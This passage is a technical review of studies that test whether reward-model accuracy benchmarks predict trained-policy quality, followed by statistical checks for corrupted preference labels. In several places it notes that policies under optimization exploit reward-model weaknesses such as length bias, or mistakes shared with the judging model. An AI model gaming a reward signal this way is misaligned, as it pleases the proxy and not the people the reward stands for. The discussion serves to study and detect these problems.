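Wen and colleagues ran the test closest to the problem of corrupted labels, using ten reward models trained with different shares of flipped labels. They trained all ten from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. The flips overlapped, so training sets with 5% and 15% of labels flipped would differ in only 10% of their labels. Each model served as the gold reward for the other nine, giving 90 combinations of proxy and gold. The researchers optimized the policy, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by best-of-1,280 sampling and by PPO without a KL penalty.

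They scored each result with a "normalised drop ratio":

(J(policy optimized for the proxy) − J(starting policy)) / (J(policy optimized for the gold) − J(starting policy))

where J is the average gold reward. If optimizing for the gold reward raises J from 0 to 2, and optimizing for the proxy raises it to 1.5, the ratio is 0.75. Despite the name, a higher ratio means a better policy. A positive correlation with accuracy therefore means that more accurate proxies gave better policies.

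| Relation between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The last row shows how well the resulting policy ranks when a developer picks the most accurate proxy. The score is 1 if that policy ranks first among the nine, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Picking a proxy at random would average 0.31. Picking the most accurate one does clearly better but often misses the best policy.

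Accuracy therefore only partly reflects label corruption. Based on the Pearson correlations, accuracy accounts for 57% of the variation in best-of-N results and 41% for PPO in these experiments. The unexplained variation is large enough that reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different policies.

The setting also favors accuracy in one respect, because Wen and colleagues measured it as agreement with the gold model on RewardBench responses, which made the test labels correct by definition. A developer whose held-out labels come from the same faulty process as the training labels doesn't have test labels known to be correct. But most of the gold models were corrupted, so a proxy trained on cleaner labels counts as wrong whenever it disagrees with one of them.

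Wen and colleagues also trained reward models on increasing amounts of the same data. Accuracy correlated much less with best-of-N results across these models than across a set built from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They suspect that the models trained on different amounts of data were too similar in accuracy for the differences to matter.

Expected calibration error barely predicted the outcome, with a Spearman correlation of 0.173 for best-of-N and 0.063 for PPO. Accuracy on the same responses reached 0.656 and 0.671. One would expect calibration error to correlate this weakly if label noise can either raise or lower it, depending on how overconfident the model was to begin with.

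### Which test pairs predict best

Wen and colleagues varied the test set to see what would strengthen the correlation. Collecting five responses per prompt instead of two, and comparing all ten pairs, raised the Spearman correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. When the total number of responses was fixed, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. When the number of simulated human comparisons was fixed instead, and some were wrong, extra responses per prompt helped for best-of-N but not noticeably for PPO.

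The measure with the highest correlations, 0.677 and 0.688, was Chatterjee's ξ. To compute it, sort the N responses to a prompt by gold reward, let R₁, R₂ and so on be their proxy ranks in that order, and add up the jumps between neighbors:

ξ = 1 − 3·Σ|Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ| / (N² − 1)

Using ξ is risky when labels may be corrupted, because a reward model that had learned its preferences backward would score as well as one that had learned them correctly. Five responses in perfect order give four jumps of one rank each, so ξ is 0.5. Five responses in exactly reversed order give the same jumps and the same ξ.

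Sampling the test responses from the policy didn't reliably raise the correlation. Replacing the original RewardBench responses with ones from Llama-3-8B, the policy in the experiment, lowered it from 0.753 to 0.644 for best-of-N and raised it from 0.610 to 0.648 for PPO. The quality of the paired responses mattered more. The most informative pairs for best-of-N combined a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, they combined a very good response with a middling one, presumably because PPO pushes the policy further toward the top of the gold ranking.

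The choice of prompts also mattered. Accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of 0.610 with best-of-N results on math, while accuracy on any other category had a correlation of at most 0.343 with those results. The match between categories did not hold for PPO, where accuracy on math had a correlation of only 0.145 with results on math. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO because they all change the same policy.

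A moderate KL penalty made PPO's results more predictable. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.484 without a penalty to 0.669 with a penalty weight of 0.05, then slipped to 0.627 at 0.10. The mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.516 to 0.375 over the same range, so the most accurate proxy became less likely to produce the best policy even as the overall ordering improved. The main experiment gave a correlation of 0.610, rather than 0.484, for what should be the same reward models and setting. A difference of a few hundredths between two kinds of test pairs therefore means little.

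### Policies judged by people

Frick and colleagues replaced the gold reward model with human votes. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has 12 metrics across 12 domains. Some metrics compare a reward model's preferences with 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, and others check whether the model prefers correct answers to incorrect ones. To find out which metrics predict how well trained policies perform, they trained a policy with each of nine popular reward models.

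Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers made one preference pair per prompt, with the model's top-scored response as the winner and a randomly chosen response as the loser. They then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO, which doesn't generate new responses during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

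| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| *No training* | | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

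Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor in the benchmark. Frick and colleagues report that its Pearson correlation with the Arena scores was 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt, possibly because a policy can exploit any weak area in the reward model. Accuracy at picking correct answers, averaged over five subjects, was less predictive, with a correlation of 0.60 with the Arena scores.

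RewardBench did worse than either. Among these nine reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with a lower Arena score. Frick and colleagues chose the nine partly for their high RewardBench rankings, so the comparison covers only the top of that leaderboard and doesn't show that RewardBench fails to distinguish good reward models from bad ones.

Accuracy's success as a predictor also depends heavily on the two closely related Athene models. The correlation between the accuracies and scores in the table is 0.71, but it falls to 0.28 without them. The policies were also close together, with 44 points between the best and worst, which means that people would prefer the best policy to the worst about 56% of the time.

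Accuracy on individual pairs predicted policy quality better than accuracy on averages. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank the 20 language models that wrote the test responses. Skywork Gemma 27B's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, but the model had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs and produced one of the weakest policies. Across the nine reward models, agreement with the human ranking had almost no correlation with how well the trained policy performed.

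Accuracy here partly measured a preference for longer responses. A baseline that picks wordier responses agreed with 59.8% of the votes, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models achieved, but with only 6.1% when the shorter response had won. The people who judged the trained policies were also Arena visitors, so a reward model that favored long responses, as the voters did, could gain in both its accuracy and its policy's Arena score. After Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the measures based on human votes predicted them slightly less well, while those based on correctness did as well as before.

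### When best-of-N and PPO disagree

RewardBench 2 offers the largest comparison. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on it, then used each one to pick among 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks of math, coding, knowledge and other skills. The average result across those seven had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. *RewardEval*, listed by ICLR, has the same abstract apart from the name, so it is the same benchmark and not independent evidence.

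The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but too many of those models' 16 responses were correct, so the reward models had little to choose between. The 0.87 therefore applies to a policy with plenty of room for improvement.

The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy with 17 of the reward models and averaged its scores on nine tasks. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1.

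| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, trained on the policy's kind of prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from another model, or trained only on other prompts | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies are within 1.2 points of one another. That range may be mostly chance, because two of the nine have the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, and their policies still ended 0.8 points apart.

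The experiment may have understated the differences between policies trained with different reward models, for two reasons. The researchers reported the best checkpoint of each run, so a policy that improved and then declined under over-optimization would be scored at its peak. They also tried a variety of training settings and kept the best result. A developer who can't reliably find the best checkpoint might see larger differences between reward models of different quality.

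The last row shows an effect that accuracy can't measure. The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and the best best-of-N results. But under PPO, they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, compared with at least 5.4 for the nine Tulu models. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model and differ only in later training, so the mismatch between them seems small. The gap remained under a second setting of the KL penalty.

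Malik and colleagues don't establish the cause, but they found that reward models slightly favor responses from the model they were built from. A reward model built from Llama Instruct might therefore train a Tulu policy to write more like Llama, which wouldn't necessarily improve its answers. In best-of-N sampling, however, the reward model can only choose among responses that Tulu already produces.

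The scores for all 17 reward models make it possible to see how much the correlation depends on which ones a researcher includes.

| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| All except the three trained on flipped labels | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine sound Tulu models | 0.72 | −0.26 |

For best-of-N, higher benchmark scores go with better results in every row. For PPO, removing three deliberately damaged reward models changes the correlation from strongly positive to equally strongly negative. The damaged models were bad enough to account for most of the positive correlation. Without them, the poor results of the high-scoring Llama models make the correlation negative.

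### A matched pair with flipped labels

One of the three damaged reward models has a close counterpart among the nine sound ones. Both started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and trained for one epoch on the same preference data at the same learning rate, but the damaged model learned from flipped labels. Malik and colleagues tested both on several benchmarks.

| | Original labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
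| PPE, accuracy on human votes | 62.5% | 62.2% |
| PPE, accuracy on correct answers | 59.2% | 54.5% |
| RM-Bench | 65.9 | 56.4 |
| RewardBench | 76.2 | 67.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 55.6 | 42.0 |
| Best-of-16 result | 51.5 | 49.8 |
| PPO result (54.1 before training) | 60.7 | 56.4 |

Accuracy on human votes fell by 0.3 points, while the improvement from PPO fell by about two thirds, from 6.6 points to 2.3. A developer who looked only at accuracy on human votes would have missed the damage, since the damaged model still scored higher than four of the nine sound ones.

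The other benchmarks did reveal the damage, with the damaged model scoring more than eight points below the weakest undamaged one on RewardBench and nearly eight below on RewardBench 2. Its accuracy on human votes may have held up because those votes partly follow features such as length, which a reward model can learn even when many labels are wrong. The evidence comes from a single pair of reward models, and Malik and colleagues don't give the share of labels they flipped, so it shows that a large loss can go unnoticed but not how often it does.

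More severe corruption was easy to see in the benchmark scores. The second damaged model scored 21.9 on RewardBench 2, slightly below the 25 expected from guessing, and the policy stayed at its starting score of 54.2. The third scored 6.1, which means it mostly ranked the wrong responses higher, and the policy fell to 38.0. The unchanged 54.2 comes from the best checkpoint, so it doesn't show that training with a reward model that guesses is harmless. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a reward model with near-chance accuracy made the policy worse.

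### Benchmarks designed to predict better

Better-chosen test pairs might predict trained policies more accurately than RewardBench does. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 ways of building a test from the same math problems. Math answers are either right or wrong, so disagreement among people can't affect the result.

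They first measured how badly each of 14 public reward models suffered from over-optimization. With f as the gold reward and g as the proxy reward, both plotted against the square root of the KL divergence for best-of-N sampling, the measure is

γ = ∫|f − g| / ∫f

γ is 0 when the two curves coincide and grows as they separate. In one version, f was the score from a strong reward model, and in the other it was the share of correct answers. Computing γ for a single reward model took more than 500,000 response evaluations, so the researchers looked for a small test that would predict it. The table gives r², the share of variation explained, for two policies, using the version based on correct answers.

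| Correct responses | Incorrect responses | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a GPT-4 base model | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One written by a person | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a GPT-4 base model | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
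| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row uses RewardBench's math test, and accuracy on it barely predicts how trained policies perform. The test pairs correct solutions written by humans with incorrect ones written by a model. The human solutions average 219 tokens because people skip steps, while GPT-4o's rewrites of them average 407. A reward model can therefore tell the two sides of a RewardBench pair apart by length or style, without checking the math. If the correct solutions are rewritten to look like machine output and the incorrect ones come from several language models, the reward model has to rely on the content.

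Benchmark designs that predicted γ better generally also predicted optimized policies better, though best-of-N and PPO again differed. In the last two rows, an example counts as correct only if every correct response outscores every incorrect one. This strict accuracy tracked best-of-N results closely and PPO results less closely. One design explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. Another predicted γ more accurately, with an r² near 0.9, but explained 74% of the variation in PPO results. Kim and colleagues read this as a warning against tuning a benchmark to match over-optimization as closely as possible. The warning is sensible, but with 14 reward models the difference between 74% and 83% could easily be chance.

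The link between γ and best-of-N results is also partly circular, since γ is computed from best-of-N curves on the same problems. The PPO results and the results on a second set of problems, from the Chinese college entrance exam, are more independent evidence. Outside math, Kim and colleagues tested nine reward models, using only best-of-16. Their benchmark design predicted code results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. For safety, their design's r² was not significant, although its rank correlation exceeded 0.6, while RM-Bench's was strongly negative.

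Two other benchmarks report success with less detail about reinforcement learning. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can pick the best of several responses to real user prompts, with an AI model as the judge. Its validation found a positive correlation using best-of-N sampling, which leaves open whether the same ranking would hold under PPO.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the response that suits a particular user. For each of 2,830 questions, an AI model wrote one response to follow the user's own criteria and another to ignore them. The best system, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right response at most 76% of the time. Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts best-of-N and PPO results significantly better than earlier personalization benchmarks.

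One reason may be that Ma and colleagues used the users' criteria both to build the benchmark's test pairs and to judge the optimized policies. That is a fair way to design a test for a known purpose, but it doesn't show that the benchmark would predict quality by other criteria. The pairs also differ somewhat in general quality. On questions about society and culture, human raters gave the preferred responses 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. The gap on personal criteria was far larger, at 4.93 against 1.49.

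### Accurate reward models with worse policies

Some studies found that the most accurate reward model did not produce the best policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained policies to give relevant, factual and complete answers to questions. Policies trained with moderately accurate reward models did better than those trained with highly accurate ones.

The finding is weaker than the title suggests. It comes from one question-answering dataset and from reward models built on Longformer, a small text encoder that predates current language models. Reward models that differ in accuracy usually differ in other ways too, such as how much their scores vary across a policy's responses, so the experiments can't show that higher accuracy itself did harm. The results are consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that a perfectly accurate reward model can train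 a policy slowly if its scores barely vary.

In a 2026 test with 13 reward models and four policies, Shang and colleagues found that their harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count errors that would probably not affect training, usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy. But the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative, so they left most of the variation between trained policies unexplained.

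### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Reward models | Optimization | Judge of the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, with different flip rates | Best-of-1,280 | Another of the ten | Spearman 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | The same 10 | PPO | Another of the ten | Spearman 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 high-ranking public models | DPO | Human votes | Pearson 0.77 for accuracy on votes, negative for RewardBench |
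| Malik and colleagues | 113 of widely varying quality | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | Pearson 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17, three of them damaged | PPO | Nine benchmarks | Pearson 0.72, or −0.72 without the damaged models |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 used for math | PPO | Correct answers | r² above 0.83 for one design, 0.74 for another |
| Chen and colleagues | Longformer models | Reinforcement learning | Relevance, factuality and completeness | Best policies at moderate accuracy |
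| Shang and colleagues | 13, with four policies | Reinforcement learning | Gold reward | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

The range of reward models has a predictable effect. Suppose accuracy and policy quality follow a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, and their correlation is r across a broad set of reward models. In a narrower set whose accuracies have u times the original standard deviation, the correlation is

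r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation starts at 0.87, halving the spread of accuracies lowers it to 0.66, and cutting the spread to a quarter lowers it to 0.40. A benchmark that predicts results well across 113 reward models can therefore predict them poorly among the top ten, even if nothing is wrong with the benchmark. PPO makes this worse because the relationship isn't linear. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, PPO results rise steeply among bad reward models and then level off.

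A developer can use any reasonable benchmark with trustworthy labels to check whether a pipeline has reversed most of its labels, since this is a broad comparison, like telling a damaged model from a sound one. Checking whether this month's labels are somewhat worse than last month's is a narrower comparison, like choosing among the top ten models.

Correlations from small samples are very uncertain. For a correlation of 0.77 from nine reward models, the standard 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95. For 0.4 from 13 reward models, it runs from −0.19 to 0.78, so the two results don't contradict each other. For 0.87 from 113 reward models, the interval is much narrower, from 0.82 to 0.91. All three intervals are too narrow, because they treat the reward models as independent when many share a base model or training data. Wen and colleagues' 90 combinations aren't independent either, since they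 come from only ten reward models.

How well accuracy predicts the trained policy also depends on the type of optimization. The result of best-of-N depends directly on how the reward model ranks the starting policy's responses, which is close to what accuracy measures. PPO changes the responses during training, so its result also depends on reward variance, the penalty, the length of training and the reward model's behavior on text it has never seen. Frick and colleagues' version of DPO lies in between, because the reward model ranked the starting policy's responses once and the policy then trained on those rankings without exploring further. They note that their favorable result for accuracy may not carry over to PPO.

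Building a reward model from the same model as the policy can raise or lower the correlation, depending on which reward models a study includes. Wen and colleagues built all their reward models this way, which removed the mismatch that hurt Malik and colleagues' Llama models. Frick and colleagues used reward models from several families, so such mismatches could account for some of their unexplained variation, but nine reward models are too few to tell.

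The choice of judge for the final policy can also favor a particular test. If people vote on the policy's outputs, accuracy on human votes has an advantage because both depend on some of the same features. A personal benchmark has a similar advantage if the policy is judged by the personal criteria it measures. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the judge is another reward model with the same architecture as the proxy and much of the same training data, so the two may share mistakes. Optimization can then exploit a shared mistake without lowering the judge's score, known as the gold reward, and the proxy looks better than it would if a person judged the policy.

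## Checks that respond to label corruption

A developer who suspects that a new batch of labels is worse than an old one has to compare two similar reward models, and a single accuracy figure is a poor way to do that. Other checks respond more strongly to corrupted labels, but most need something extra, such as a reference model trained on trusted labels, fresh human judgments or repeated training runs. Researchers have tested some of these checks on labels they flipped on purpose. Others are untested proposals based on the arithmetic of label noise.

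### Comparing two models pair by pair

The most direct check compares the suspect reward model with a reference model on the same held-out pairs. The developer has to trust both the labels used to train the reference model and the labels on the held-out pairs.

Wu's HH-RLHF test set has 8,552 pairs, so a single model's accuracy of about 67% has a standard error of 0.51 points. Flipping 10% of the training labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, which is less than two standard errors and could be mistaken for chance variation.

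McNemar's test is more sensitive because it uses only the pairs on which the two models differ. Let b be the number of pairs that only the reference model orders correctly, and c the number that only the suspect model orders correctly. If the models are equally accurate, each of these pairs is a fair coin toss, so b − c has a standard deviation of √(b + c), and the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

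At 10% flips, the two models ordered 11.3% of the pairs differently, or about 966. The 0.9-point drop means b exceeds c by about 77, which gives z = 77/31 = 2.5. Two equally accurate models would differ by at least this much in about one of every 80 comparisons.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons wherever two models answer the same questions, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the same advice, since the extra precision requires no new data. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), the chance of detecting a difference this way depends on the number of test items, the size of the difference and how often the models agree. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs needed is roughly

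n = 7.8 · d / Δ²

where d is the ranking change rate and Δ is the drop in accuracy. The next table applies this to Wu's results and shows how many pairs an unpaired comparison would need.

| Training labels flipped | Ranking change rate | Accuracy drop | Pairs needed, paired | Pairs needed, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.3% | 0.9 points | 11,000 | 43,000 |
| 30% | 20.4% | 4.5 points | 790 | 1,800 |
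| 50% | 43.7% | 17.4 points | 110 | 120 |

Wu ran McNemar's test on 25 pairings of a clean model with a corrupted one. The test detected the corruption in 64% of pairings when 10% of labels were flipped, and in all of them when 20% or more were flipped. The 64% is close to the formula's prediction of about 70%.

Two models can differ significantly in accuracy even if their labels are equally clean, because retraining on the same labels with a new random seed also changes accuracy a little. Suppose the seed alone moves accuracy by a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With Wu's test set and ranking change rate, McNemar's test would then find a significant difference between two models trained on equally clean labels about 29% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Wu's table has no comparisons between clean models, so it doesn't show the test's actual false positive rate. A developer can estimate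 that rate by training a few reference models with different seeds and testing them against one another.

Test pairs that share a prompt can also cause false alarms, because a model that misreads the prompt may get all of those pairs wrong. Miller gives a standard error formula that treats related questions as a cluster. On a reading test with many questions per passage, this formula gave a standard error three times as large as treating the questions as independent.

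The test is most misleading when the held-out labels have the same faults as the training labels. In the constructed example where annotators favor much longer responses, it would wrongly indicate, with high confidence, that the worse model is better.

### Testing several models at once

Training several models on each set of labels reduces the influence of any one seed. Wu compared five models trained on clean labels with five trained on corrupted labels, using a test from *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020). The test checks whether two sets of comparisons between the same items have the same winning probabilities.

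Suppose k models on each side score a pair, and X of the reference models and Y of the suspect models prefer the first response. The pair contributes

t = [ k(X² − X + Y² − Y) − 2(k − 1)XY ] / (2k(k − 1))

The average value of t is k(p − q)²/2, where p and q are the chances that a newly trained model of each kind prefers the first response. If the labels make no difference, p equals q and the average is zero. The sum of t over all pairs therefore reflects ranking changes in either direction, including those that cancel out in accuracy.

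Wu's total was 97 with 10% of the labels flipped, 327 with 20%, 616 with 30% and 1,989 with 50%. All four totals were significant at the 1% level.

One model per side is not enough to detect a difference reliably without further assumptions about the probabilities. Rastogi and colleagues proved that no test can do this with at most one comparison of each pair from each side. With a single vote, X is either 0 or 1, so X² − X in the formula is always zero.

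Rastogi and colleagues' permutation test pools the votes on each pair, reassigns them to the two sides at random, and checks how often the shuffled total is at least as large as the real one. This treats votes on different pairs as independent, but each reward model supplies thousands of votes, and an unusual seed can affect many of them together. Shuffling whole models avoids this problem. With five models per side, there are 252 ways to divide them, and swapping the two sides gives the same total, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%. The minimum is 2.9% with four models per side and 10% with three, so this test needs at least four per side to reach significance at the 5% level.

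The same test could compare labels directly, without reward models. Rastogi and colleagues used it to show that people's direct comparisons differ from comparisons derived from their numerical ratings. A developer could have two annotation teams label the same pairs, with each team labeling every pair at least twice. Nobody seems to have tried this on corrupted preference data.

### Scale-free margins and hard pairs

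The mean margin responds to label flips much more strongly than accuracy does. Wu found that with 10% of labels flipped, the mean margin fell by 0.36 standard deviations of the pair-by-pair change, or about 33 standard errors with 8,552 pairs. But a lower learning rate or a shorter training run also shrinks margins, and uniform shrinkage is harmless for best-of-N sampling. The effect size is also a poor measure of how bad the labels are, because it hardly grew with more flips, reaching 0.42 at 20% and 0.45 at 50%.

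Dividing the mean margin by the standard deviation of the margins gives a ratio that does not depend on the scale of the rewards. Using this ratio as a check requires trusted labels to determine the sign of each margin and an earlier value for comparison. Researchers have not tested this proposed check as a detector of label corruption.

Wu's figures suggest that the ratio of the mean margin to the margins' standard deviation would mostly repeat what accuracy shows. The models trained with 50% of labels flipped had margins near zero, so the effect size of 0.45 between the clean models' margins and theirs is roughly the clean models' own ratio. If margins are normally distributed, a ratio of 0.45 means that 67% of them are positive, which is about the clean models' accuracy. The ratio's advantage is that, near this value, it takes about a third fewer pairs than accuracy to reach the same certainty.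 Like accuracy, it can miss a small group of reversed pairs.

Accuracy on hard pairs is likely to fall sooner than overall accuracy, since near-ties lose their order first. To check for this, evaluators can collect pairs of similar quality, have trusted people relabel them, and compare the suspect model's accuracy with a reference model's. If the two models rank 40% of these pairs differently and accuracy drops from 65% to 58%, 640 pairs are enough to detect the drop. Evaluators should choose the pairs using a third model or human quality ratings, rather than taking those with the smallest margins under the reference model. The reference model is close to guessing on those pairs by construction, so the suspect model will look good by comparison.

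Relabeling works poorly on the closest pairs. If three quarters of people prefer one response, a majority of five annotators picks it 90% of the time, but if only 60% prefer it, the figure drops to 68%. Pairs with checkable answers, such as programs that pass or fail a test, avoid this problem. Harder benchmarks exposed the flipped labels in Malik and colleagues' matched pair of models. This is encouraging, but it is only one case.

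### A corruption ladder

Developers can estimate how bad a batch of labels is by comparing the reward model trained on it with models trained on deliberately corrupted data. They make copies of a trusted dataset, randomly flip 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in each, train a reward model on each copy, and look for the one that performs most like the suspect model.

Flips compound. If a share ε of the labels is already wrong at random and the developer flips a further share δ, every preference keeps

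(1 − 2ε)(1 − 2δ)

of its distance from 50%. Suppose the suspect model performs like a model trained on trusted data with 15% added flips, and the trusted data already had an error rate of 10%. The factor is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the suspect labels have an error rate of about 22%. Without an estimate for the trusted data, the ladder shows only how much worse the new labels are.

Accuracy gives only an imprecise estimate of the share of flipped labels. On Wu's scale, a model 1.7 points less accurate than the clean one falls halfway between 10% and 20% flips. Sampling error on 8,552 pairs makes that estimate uncertain by about 4 percentage points in each direction, and differences between seeds add more uncertainty.

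A developer with no trusted batch can still flip more labels in the suspect data and measure how quickly the margins shrink. The first few wrong labels remove most of the margin on strong preferences, so flipping another 10% of labels should shrink the margins proportionally less if the dataset already has many wrong labels. The calculation below assumes a model that learns the labels' log-odds exactly.

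| Dataset | Margin | Margin after flipping 10% more | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of people prefer A, no errors | 4.60 | 2.11 | 46% |
| 99% prefer A, 20% of labels already flipped | 1.35 | 1.02 | 76% |
| 79% prefer A, no errors | 1.35 | 1.02 | 76% |

The last two rows are identical because they have the same labels, about 79% of which favor A. Retraining cannot separate wrong labels from honest disagreement if each person judged each pair only once. Near-ties are even less informative because they keep 80% of their margin at any existing error rate.

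Shen and colleagues have retrained with known flips to compare datasets, but using the ladder to estimate an unknown error rate is still a proposal. The estimate also assumes that errors are random, and Pan and colleagues note that real ones typically aren't. In Wu's experiment, reversing the hardest 30% of pairs changed almost as many rankings as randomizing every label, so the ladder would have put the error rate near 50%. A second ladder with flips on hard pairs would show how much the estimate depends on this assumption. Three steps with four seeds each take twelve training runs, which require little compute for a small reward model but a lot for one with 70 billion parameters.

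### Asking annotators again

Having two annotators label the same pairs gives an estimate of the label error rate without training a model. If true preferences are fixed and each annotator errs independently at rate ε, they disagree on a share D = 2ε(1 − ε) of pairs. The InstructGPT labelers disagreed on 27% of pairs, which implies an error rate of about 16% under these assumptions. With 1,000 repeated pairs, sampling error makes the estimated error rate uncertain by about two percentage points in each direction.

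*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) suggests having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data. For HH-RLHF that would be about 8,000 pairs, more than this purpose requires. The formula changes if the second annotator is more reliable than the first. With an error rate of η for the second annotator,

ε = (D − η) / (1 − 2η)

When experts disagree with 27% of the original labels, the original labels' error rate is 27% if the experts never err, 24% if they err 5% of the time, and 16% if they err as often as the original annotators.

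Honest disagreement inflates the estimate. If people split evenly on half of the pairs and always agree on the other half, two of them will disagree on 25% of pairs on average, and the formula gives an error rate of 15% even though nobody has made a mistake. It helps to have the same people judge some pairs again after a few days, because stable differences in taste don't make people contradict themselves. They must not see their first choices when they do this, because Wu's participants rarely objected when they were shown the wrong choice as their own.

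Shared mistakes have the opposite effect, since annotators with the same bias agree. The direction of the disagreements can expose such a bias if the second group doesn't have it. Suppose careful annotators disagree with 270 of 1,000 labels, and the original label favors the longer response in 170 of those cases. If the errors were random, about 135 would favor the longer response. The excess of 35 is more than four standard errors, treating each disagreement as a coin toss, as McNemar's test does. This proposed use of repeat labels needs no model and can be repeated for any feature, such as position on the screen, annotator or topic. Testing 20 features at the 5% level should produce about one false alarm.

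### Agreement between models and surface features

Reward models trained on different halves of a dataset learn different random errors, so frequent disagreement between them suggests noise. This check needs no labels and works on the policy's own responses. If the two models disagree on the order of a fraction s of the pairs and their scores are jointly normal, the correlation between their scores is cos(πs). The square root of that value is each model's correlation with what the two have in common. This second correlation is 0.90 at 20% disagreement and 0.77 at 30%.

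Disagreement between reward models trained on separate halves of a dataset needs to be compared with the disagreement from halves of a trusted dataset of the same size, because models trained on less data also disagree more. Training both models on the same full dataset would hide some of the noise, since both would see the same wrong labels. Neither version detects systematic errors, because both models learn them. Researchers have often measured agreement between reward models, but the split-half test for label corruption is only a proposal here.

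Correlations between scores and surface features take almost no computation. Wu computed them for 13 features, including length, punctuation and the number of list items, across all 17,104 responses in the test set. With 10% of labels flipped, the correlation with length rose from 0.16 to 0.22, a change of about four standard errors even if each pair of responses counts only once. It rose no further at 20%, so it is better for detecting corruption than for measuring how much there is. The Pearson and rank correlations diverged at 50%, so both are worth computing.

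Longer answers can be better, so a correlation between reward and length is not necessarily a fault. A developer can test whether the model rewards length rather than quality by measuring accuracy separately on trusted pairs where the shorter response is better and on those where the longer response is better. If accuracy falls on the first group and rises on the second, the model has learned to reward length.

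### Flagging individual labels

Some methods are designed to identify which labels are wrong. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, shuffling the order of the data each time. They defined the strength of a preference as the average margin across the ten models. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength, meaning the models on average gave a higher score to the response the annotator had rejected, even though they had trained on that label.

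GPT-4 relabeled the validation set as a check on the strength measure. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those with strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. A reward model trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest strength did worse than guessing, and reversing those labels fixed this.

The weakest pairs do contradict the rest, but the quarter of pairs that are negative aren't necessarily mislabeled. If people split 75 to 25 on every pair, an ideal reward model would rank a quarter of the pairs opposite to their labels, even though none of the labels would be a mistake.

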